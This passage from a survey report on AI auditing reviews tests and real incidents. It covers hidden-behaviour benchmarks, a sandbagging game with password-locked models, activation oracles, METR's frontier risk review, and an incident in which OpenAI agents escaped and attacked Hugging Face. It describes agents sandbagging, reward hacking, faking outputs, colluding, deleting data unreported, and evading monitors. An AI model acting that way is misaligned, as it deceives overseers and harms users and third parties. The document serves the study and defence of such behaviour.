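| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
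| Chat and text completion, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and any of these three without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, the open-source auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that changes activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. These tools were no better than chatting until a second copy of Haiku wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The improvement therefore came from using the tools more thoroughly, without a more capable helper.

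User sampling worked especially well on models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When these models had to write users' messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated staff of different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another, while ordinary chat rarely revealed it.

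The researchers call all three tools black-box, but an ordinary chat service doesn't let people write the model's half of the conversation or remove the conversation format. Outsiders would need an interface that allows both, which a developer could provide without revealing anything about the model's internals. In this test, that kind of access helped auditors more than access to the internals did.

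The five tools that read or changed activations made little difference on average across the 56 models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the harsher training. They helped most with particular behaviours. The investigator identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with automated text completion.

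No tool helped much on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the harsher training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and the best tool beat ordinary chat by 2.1 points.

The investigator caused some of the failures. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the flaw. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. AuditBench's main results come from a single investigator, so they can't settle how much capability an investigator needs.

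The scoring was also generous, since the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model had a flaw, so the test didn't measure whether the investigator could recognise a model without one, as a real auditor must.

### Training a model to report its own flaw

Another approach is to make the flawed model describe its own flaw. Researchers start with many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They train an introspector, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of these versions to make it answer correctly when asked what it has learned. They then add the introspector to a new version whose behaviour they don't know and ask the same question.

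It is hard to get enough examples, since each one is a whole fine-tuned model. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) of Google DeepMind had 520 versions of Qwen3 14B, and an ordinary introspector soon memorised them. They made extra examples by averaging the weights of existing versions. If a weight is 0.2 in one version and 0.6 in another, it is 0.4 in an equal mixture. The mixture tends to show some of both behaviours, so a language model combines the two descriptions into one correct answer. This takes far less computation than fine-tuning another model.

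The researchers tested the introspectors on AuditBench's 56 Qwen models, asking each one 50 questions. Mixtures increased the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. On models that had learned from documents and received the harsher concealment training, the gain was only 0.36 points. These figures aren't comparable with the Llama results, because each answer counted separately here, while the investigator in the Llama tests had ten guesses.

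The introspector needs the subject model's weights and works only on versions of the model it was trained for. It would suit an outside group checking the many fine-tuned versions of a popular open-weight model.

### A game about deliberate underperformance

UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI tested a harder kind of concealment, in which a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes their game, which also included models that were not hiding any ability, so the auditors could lose by being too suspicious.

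The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Cedar was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks that used software tools, and its password was a two-space indent in the tool descriptions instead of the usual four. The other three did not sandbag and were included to mislead the auditors. Baobab used too many double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger.

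In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could talk to the models and read their activations. It classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three healthy models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It judged Yew to be sandbagging, even though Yew was practically the same model as the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B that the team had as a trusted comparison.

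In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained a model on a single correct solution written by Claude Opus and measured how much the model's accuracy rose. Cedar improved so much on several tests that the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared Maple but became less sure about Oak, so the team's final score was two out of five.

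The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's accuracy rose by about 35 points. They also tried three other methods then, marked with an asterisk in the table. Success with these is weaker evidence because the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Conversations | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
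| Prompts meant to improve performance | Conversations | Unreliable, with false alarms |
| Having the model write users' messages | Raw text input | Not useful |
| Probes for deception | Activations | Detected Cedar, but harmless habits also set them off |
| Probes for sandbagging* | Activations | About as useful as deception probes |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Activations | Some suspicious features, but unclear value |
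| Adding random noise to the weights* | Changing the weights | Inconsistent |
| Training on a solution from the same test | Fine-tuning | Restored both sandbaggers' full ability, with some false alarms |
| Training on a solution from another test | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar but not Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Fine-tuning | Not useful |

The probe results show that access alone isn't enough. The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to rely on them. Baobab's double negatives also triggered high scores, and the team had no good way to correct for that.

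The comparison between types of access wasn't quite fair. The red team could train its models to defeat transcript analysis, but the rules did not let it train them against tools that read activations. Those tools might have done worse if the red team had been free to train against them too.

The most useful result is that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Baobab's accuracy on a science test also rose by 10 points after training on one solution, so a large improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. But someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it briefly and measure the result, without knowing why it improved. This requires permission to fine-tune the model and at least one correct solution. A correct solution may be hard to find when the model is more capable than any available helper or the task has no clear answer.

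### An audit that needed only queries

A different test suggests that outsiders sometimes need almost no access. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had language models audit small neural networks that predict whether patients with bleeding around the brain will die within a month. Liu and Yang trained all the networks on simulated patients, so they knew what each network should have learned.

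One network was trained on records from which the simulation had left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated this group's risk. On average, it would have predicted a risk of about 17% for a woman in this group when it should have predicted 50%.

GPT-6 Astra had to find the group without knowing that it existed. It had a calculator in all six runs. In three of them it also had the network's weights, while in the other three it could only enter patients' details and see the predictions. It found the group every time and identified it almost exactly. In six runs on a healthy network, it raised one false alarm, in a run where it had the weights.

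The results were similar in a separate task, in which Astra had to find planted relationships between test results and risk. With the calculator, whether or not it had the weights, it succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Without the calculator, it read networks with 353 weights reliably but struggled with networks of 3,457 weights.

A simple script was almost as good at finding the biased group. It searched combinations of characteristics in under a second and picked out women farmers over 70, who made up about half of the affected patients. A second script, which used a different method, missed the group. Two less capable GPT models also set the age limit at 70, and a third missed the group. But Liu and Yang knew what kind of group to look for when they designed the first script's search, whereas Astra designed its own, so the language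 model was most valuable before anyone knew what kind of problem to expect.

This is good news for hospitals, because they could audit a prediction tool without asking its maker for the model file. It is much weaker evidence about language models. The largest network took only 20 numbers as input and had 38,401 weights, while a 70-billion-parameter model has nearly two million times as many. An auditor can explore such a small network quite thoroughly with a few thousand well-chosen patients, but can't explore everything a person might type to a chatbot. These networks also couldn't recognise a test or try to deceive anyone. The audit relied on help from a commercial frontier model, and Liu and Yang did not try an open-weight one.

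### When auditors need an earlier version of the model

Some audits of language models need a clean model as well as the weights of the model being audited. Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, usually learn from a clean model and then examine a version with a planted flaw. In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested oracles that had no clean model to learn from, in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*.

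The experiment used versions of a small open-weight model, OLMo 2 1B, that either preferred Italian food or kept mentioning submarines in military conversations. One oracle learned from a clean model, one from an Italian-food model and one from a submarine model. Each oracle then examined both Italian-food and submarine models. As input, it received the differences between the examined model's activations and those of the model it had learned from.

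| Oracle trained on | Accuracy on Italian-food models | Accuracy on submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 65% | 69% |
| Italian-food model | 19% | 70% |
| Submarine model | 57% | 3% |

MINT Research read these figures from the authors' charts, so they are approximate, but each oracle clearly did well on the other flaw and badly on its own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports a similar failure in oracles trained on models that hide a secret word.

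Fornasiere and colleagues' tentative explanation is that an oracle learns to report what distinguishes one text from another. It would therefore learn to ignore traces of a preference for Italian food if they were present throughout its training and no correct answer ever mentioned them.

The clean model was also useful for comparison. When the oracles received the subject's activations without the clean model's activations subtracted, even the oracle trained on the clean model was right only about 23% of the time. An auditor with full access to a finished model may therefore do badly without an earlier version to compare it with.

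OLMo's developers publish every stage of its training, so anyone can get an earlier version. The developer of a closed model would have to supply one. If the flaw appeared gradually or during pre-training, even the developer may have no suitable version. However, this experiment was a worst case, because the oracles learned from models in which the flaw was fully developed. An early version with only a trace of the flaw might work better.

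### Success by level of access

The tests differed too much for their scores to be comparable with each other, but comparisons within each test show what extra access added.

| Test | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, Llama models | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs |
| | Raw text input, with automated prompts | 58.0% of runs |
| | Activations (average of five tools) | About the same as chat |
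| AuditBench, Qwen models | Weights (WaXup) | About 20% of answers |
| Sandbagging game | Conversations and activations | 1 of 5 models |
| | The same, plus fine-tuning | 2 of 5 models |
| Biased clinical network | Predictions only | 3 of 3 runs |
| | Weights | 3 of 3 runs |
| Italian-food models | Activations, with a clean earlier version | About 65% |
| | Activations, without one | About 19% |

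Reading a model's internals helped auditors less than the arguments for white-box access suggest. They gained more from intervening on the model, for example by giving it raw text or training it briefly. A developer could offer both through a controlled interface. But today's tools for reading activations are immature, and better ones could change this ranking. Cedar also shows the limits of auditing through conversation, because its transcripts contained nothing suspicious.

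### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

All this evidence depends on planted flaws being a reasonable substitute for natural ones. There is good reason to doubt this, especially for tools that read activations, because fine-tuning on a single behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of what a model represents. A planted flaw may therefore be easier to spot than a natural one.

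Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by training 61 small models, planting the same harmless quirks in different ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how well tools for reading activations detected a quirk varied widely with the training method, which suggests that the tools weren't measuring only the quirk. No simple rule predicted which models would be easy.

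Two more realistic ways of planting the quirk often made it harder to find. One mixed it into the model's normal post-training instead of adding it at the end. The other trained a clean model on conversations produced by a model with the quirk, which often hid it almost completely from the tools. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. Still, the results suggest that success on ordinary planted flaws overstates how well these tools would find natural ones.

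Planting a flaw can also leave accidental clues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models finished a reply and then wrote an imaginary response from the user. They traced this to an error in the data for the harsher concealment training, then retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor could have noticed this without learning anything about hidden behaviours.

In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the sandbagging game trained Cedar to leave no evidence, as a malicious developer might. A model that started sandbagging by itself might have to reason about when to do it, and an overseer could read that reasoning in its chain of thought. But such a model might also resist retraining in a way that Cedar did not, by performing well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and holding back again afterwards.

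## What outside evaluators have done with frontier models

Auditors of a company's real models have no known correct answers to check their findings against, and the company decides how much they see. Several organisations that don't train frontier models still published substantial findings about them in 2026.

### Inside four companies

The broadest of these studies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission.

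Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how quickly its models were improving. METR's summary of the terms does not list access to weights or activations. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details could be made public, and then wrote the public report.

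METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly when progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. As for motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue that grew out of the project, lists 44 cases of agents acting against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious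 action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which seems wise because planted flaws may represent natural ones poorly.

An outsider with black-box access to public models could have produced only part of this.

| Finding | Main evidence | Possible with black-box access to public models? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do days or weeks of expert software work | METR's tests and companies' accounts of their own use | Partly |
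| Agents often deceive or overreach on hard tasks | METR's tests, public reports and incidents that companies disclosed privately | Partly |
| The best models need written reasoning for long chains of thought | Information about the models' design | No |
| Monitors catch many harmful actions, but a skilled person can defeat them | Company information and a test inside Anthropic | No |

Inside information strengthened the finding about written reasoning. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps before it has to write something down. Other designs could pass internal results along without producing any text. METR tested the models with reasoning switched off, but a low score could also mean that a model was holding back. The companies' information about their models' designs ruled out long hidden reasoning.

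METR also had to trust some of the companies' statements, such as that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A statement about intentions can be true and still leave out an accident, like the one that affected Anthropic's training.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks that monitors with access to them would have caught the plan almost immediately. A current model would have to do that planning in its chain of thought, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for it to defeat.

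### Terms of the pilot

No company could veto the public report. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. But the companies kept other powers, and METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold them robustly to account.

A company could leave without an announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell from the published list of four participants whether a fifth took part and dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

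METR also chose to hold back a little, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The report describes the industry as a whole but does not show which company has the weakest monitors. Its main conclusions probably still reflect what METR believes, since no company had the power to change them.

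### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

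The evaluators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

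OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then twice more after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check whether anything was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This kind of sampling check is useful for any outsider whose data is chosen by the company under examination.

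The outside evaluators could not query the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. At least 96 transcripts contained faked command outputs, all of them in small trials that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) also writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nobody could have reconstructed these events by querying OpenAI's public models.

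OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stand by their conclusions but write that they were aware they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

### A helper with a stake in the case

The investigators also needed a frontier model to help read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens each, one person would need almost a century of full-time work to read them all. A model could read them in about ten minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens per minute.

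The helper was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol was lying, but could not rule it out.

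A reader of the *Brief independent investigation* asked on the forum LessWrong whether the team could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. Repeating part of the analysis with a different model would have been a sensible check, though it might not have caught everything, since Goel and colleagues found that capable models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes.

The episode is mixed evidence for the separation claim. Three people who had trained no frontier model produced a detailed account of a very complex incident, but they needed a frontier model to do it in the time they had. A specialised overseer might have read the transcripts more reliably, and this task seems like a good test for one.

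### Tests of public models

Outside evaluators can do some useful work without special permission. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results for 78 models. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

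The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so the 8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon could mean that it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the rest, or that it cheated occasionally in all of them. This ambiguity doesn't account for the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, which would be valuable information for a company choosing an agent.

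Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but also harder for readers to check it. The rates also depend on the tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five frontier models UK AISI examined cheated in its hacking tests, and that most would not admit it when asked.

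### A government test before general release

UK AISI also tests some models before the public can use them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to about 50 companies, according to The Decoder. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports in *That Mythos moment* that UK AISI had early access. The institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

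*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports UK AISI's results, which the security blog AppSec Adventures (2026) summarises. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

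A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a different simulation that no earlier model had completed, so the improvement was probably real.

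For such a test, the evaluator needs to be able to run the model but doesn't need to see its internals. The company may have to switch off filters that block requests about hacking, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigators. To test a model before release, an evaluator also needs the developer's permission.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model.

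UK AISI has continued to test models from OpenAI. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulation the institute had built. Results like this mean evaluators need harder tests, because a test that the best models pass can't measure their further improvement.

### What outside evaluation costs

Published cost figures are sparse. The Hugging Face investigators were at OpenAI for six days and used about $400,000 of computing, roughly 19 times what Choi and colleagues spent to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing free and raised the limit on its use tenfold between the first visit and the last. Few outside groups could have paid for this much computing themselves, though it was a modest addition to OpenAI's testing programme, which had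 launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking tasks alone.

A small computing budget can also make a result misleading. AISI found that raising the usual limit on an agent's computation changed how capable it appeared, how difficult its tasks could be and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. An evaluator who can't afford long runs may therefore report that a model lacks an ability that a wealthier user could bring out.

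Comparing models with people is also expensive. If an evaluator pays five experts $100 an hour, a task that takes each of them 20 hours costs $10,000, and one that takes four working weeks costs $80,000. Agents can now do some tasks that would take people weeks, so evaluators will probably have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take, like the 20 hours for UK AISI's network attack.

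Skilled staff may be harder to get than computing power. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, but it pays less than private companies do. Gray Swan gets extra help from public competitions to break models' safeguards. Since September 2024, it has run 19 contests, paid over $1 million in prizes, and collected 8.5 million conversations. This is a cheap way to search for jailbreaks, but it would not work for a confidential model.

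Evaluators also need secure computer systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during one of UK AISI's tests. According to the institute, the agents had targeted real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security and says that work remains. Testing more capable models safely will require protections that a small group may struggle to build. Developers have had the same kind of accident despite having far greater resources.

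### How long current methods will work

METR's conclusions about monitoring rely on models reasoning in readable text, which a new design could change. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues tried to identify every feature of current AI systems that oversight relies on. They interviewed 25 experts from developers, government, non-profits and universities.

They judged that existing methods largely work well on today's systems. But they expect these methods to weaken unless developers act, and they think the possible replacements are not yet mature enough to make up for this.

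| What overseers use | Value today | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The most informative signal | Reasoning in internal states instead of text |
| Actions | A basic safeguard, but not enough alone | Harmful actions that look innocent |
| Behaviour in tests | Useful, but some audits are already in doubt | Models that recognise tests |
| Stored memories and messages between systems | Readable, because they are text | Memories stored as numbers, or weights that keep changing in use |
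| Activations | Promising, but mostly experimental | Internal concepts that people can't interpret |
| Honesty training | Promising, but at an early stage | Honesty that does not carry over to real use |

Taylor and colleagues rated how likely each change was before AI research becomes fully automated, and how much damage it would do. On their scale, "likely" means a 55–75% chance. They are more confident that oversight will weaken overall than that any particular change will happen, which is reasonable when there are many possible changes. If three independent changes each had a 60% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 94%. But the changes may be related, since greater capability could cause several at once.

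Interviews are a good way to collect possible problems, including some that only developers' staff have seen, and they can show where informed people disagree. The experts interviewed were divided over whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning and whether developers could prevent harm just by monitoring and blocking actions. They also disagreed about the value of tests that tempt a model to misbehave. That disagreement matters for outside evaluators because they can often run such tests with only black-box access.

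Interviews can't measure how fast oversight is weakening. The 25 experts were not a random sample. Some chose to remain anonymous, so readers can't consider what interests those experts might have. Experts who read the same papers may also share the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This supports the concern that models can recognise tests, but it doesn't show how often they would behave differently as a result.

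Measuring a decline would require repeating the same checks on each new generation of models. UK AISI warns that nobody routinely tracks many of the relevant features, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. Outsiders are especially likely to miss it, because a developer could change a model's design without telling them, and their monitors might keep producing scores that were no longer informative.

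### Models that outsiders can't reach

Most outside groups can study only the models that companies release. In November 2026, Axios reported that leading companies have far stronger systems than the ones they have made public. Outsiders may therefore be testing their tools on models that are much easier to oversee than the ones that matter most.

The gap is wider for researchers who need to read activations or fine-tune a model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller lag than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. But AISI compared them with released models, so the lag behind the strongest internal systems must be greater, and outsiders cannot measure it.

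The Hugging Face incident shows that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company that built it. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Gray Swan could not have included such a model in its tracker. A rule requiring testing before release would not have covered it either, and would not cover Anthropic's Model 2 while that model stays internal.

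METR's pilot addressed this problem by examining companies without waiting for them to launch a model. METR considers this a much more promising way to assess misalignment than the usual tests at release, and designed the exercise so that evaluators could repeat it periodically. Its findings apply only to the agents in use in February and March 2026, and newer models may be better at planning or avoiding detection. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but a voluntary assessment can cover only the models that companies agree to show.

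## What happens when developers evaluate their own systems

Most of what the public knows about the strongest systems comes from the companies that develop them, because those companies choose which models outsiders may examine. A company's assessment of its own model can be too optimistic even if nobody lies. Evaluating a model requires many judgement calls, and a team that resolves most of its doubts in the same direction will reach a biased result, even if it could defend each decision separately.

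### How honest evaluators can go wrong

A team can only test for dangers it has thought of. It also has to notice when a test stops being useful. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate, as the investment platform Webull reported. Models score so highly on a saturated test that a team relying on it would see little change, however much the models improved.

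The result also depends on how hard the team tries. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A team that gives it one attempt will probably see a failure, while a team that gives it ten has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the model might do hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive set-up, such as sampling 1,000 answers and taking a vote. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 dangerous, partly because the method would be so impractical. But a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to spend another month looking for the most dangerous things it could do.

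Even careful checking can introduce bias if a team rechecks only alarming results. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. The team repeats every alarming test and accepts the result only if the second test confirms it. If the errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the rate of missed dangers rises from 10% to 19%. Repeating the reassuring tests as well would reveal some of those misses.

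Developers also set their own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz accepts the new wording on research but worries that the weapons threshold now considers only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. The developer might be right that it was harmless, but it would be deciding this with a finished model ready for release.

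Timing creates similar pressure, because a problem found a week before a launch is much more expensive to fix than one found months earlier. Wording matters too, because one reader may take a "low" risk of catastrophe to mean one in a million and another one in a hundred.

Companies leave some evidence out of their public reports, often for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets or not helping attackers. Readers can't judge how much the missing evidence matters. An outside reviewer who has seen it can at least tell them whether it supports the company's conclusion.

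### Two benchmark results

Two cases from 2025 show how large these effects can be. The first concerns Chatbot Arena, a site where the public judges the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

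Publishing only the highest of 27 scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If chance alone made the ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points above the average. The real versions presumably differed in quality as well, and there is nothing wrong with choosing the best one to sell. But a rival that tested only one version would get no such boost from luck, and nobody could tell the difference from the leaderboard. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

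The other case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only after this announcement. OpenAI also turned out to have had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public version of o3 solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

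This gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used a better set-up or more computation, and that the two tests used different selections of problems. The version of o3 that went on sale also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's original results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Every statement may have been true, but people who remembered the 25% would have expected far too much of the product.

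In both cases the developer wanted a high score, but it would usually prefer a low one in a test for dangerous abilities. It might therefore not use the extra computation and repeated attempts that improve a mathematics score.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports allow a more direct comparison, because METR reviewed several of them using much of the same evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

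METR agreed that the risk was low but was less sure about the hidden reasoning. It thought a model could act on something like a bad instinct without writing out a plan for a monitor to read. It still considered this unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4.

The review also improved the report. One of METR's drafts listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 and 3, in part because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Readers therefore saw less disagreement than there had been. In early 2026, METR avoided this by publishing two reviews, one of Anthropic's original text and one of its revision, and recommending that people read the review of the original.

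That original was a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic rated "very low but not negligible." METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It agreed with the rating but had doubts about Anthropic's tests for misalignment, because the model might have recognised them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

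METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude. For example, if 14% of a company's staff thought a model could replace a colleague, a random sample of 20 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

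METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

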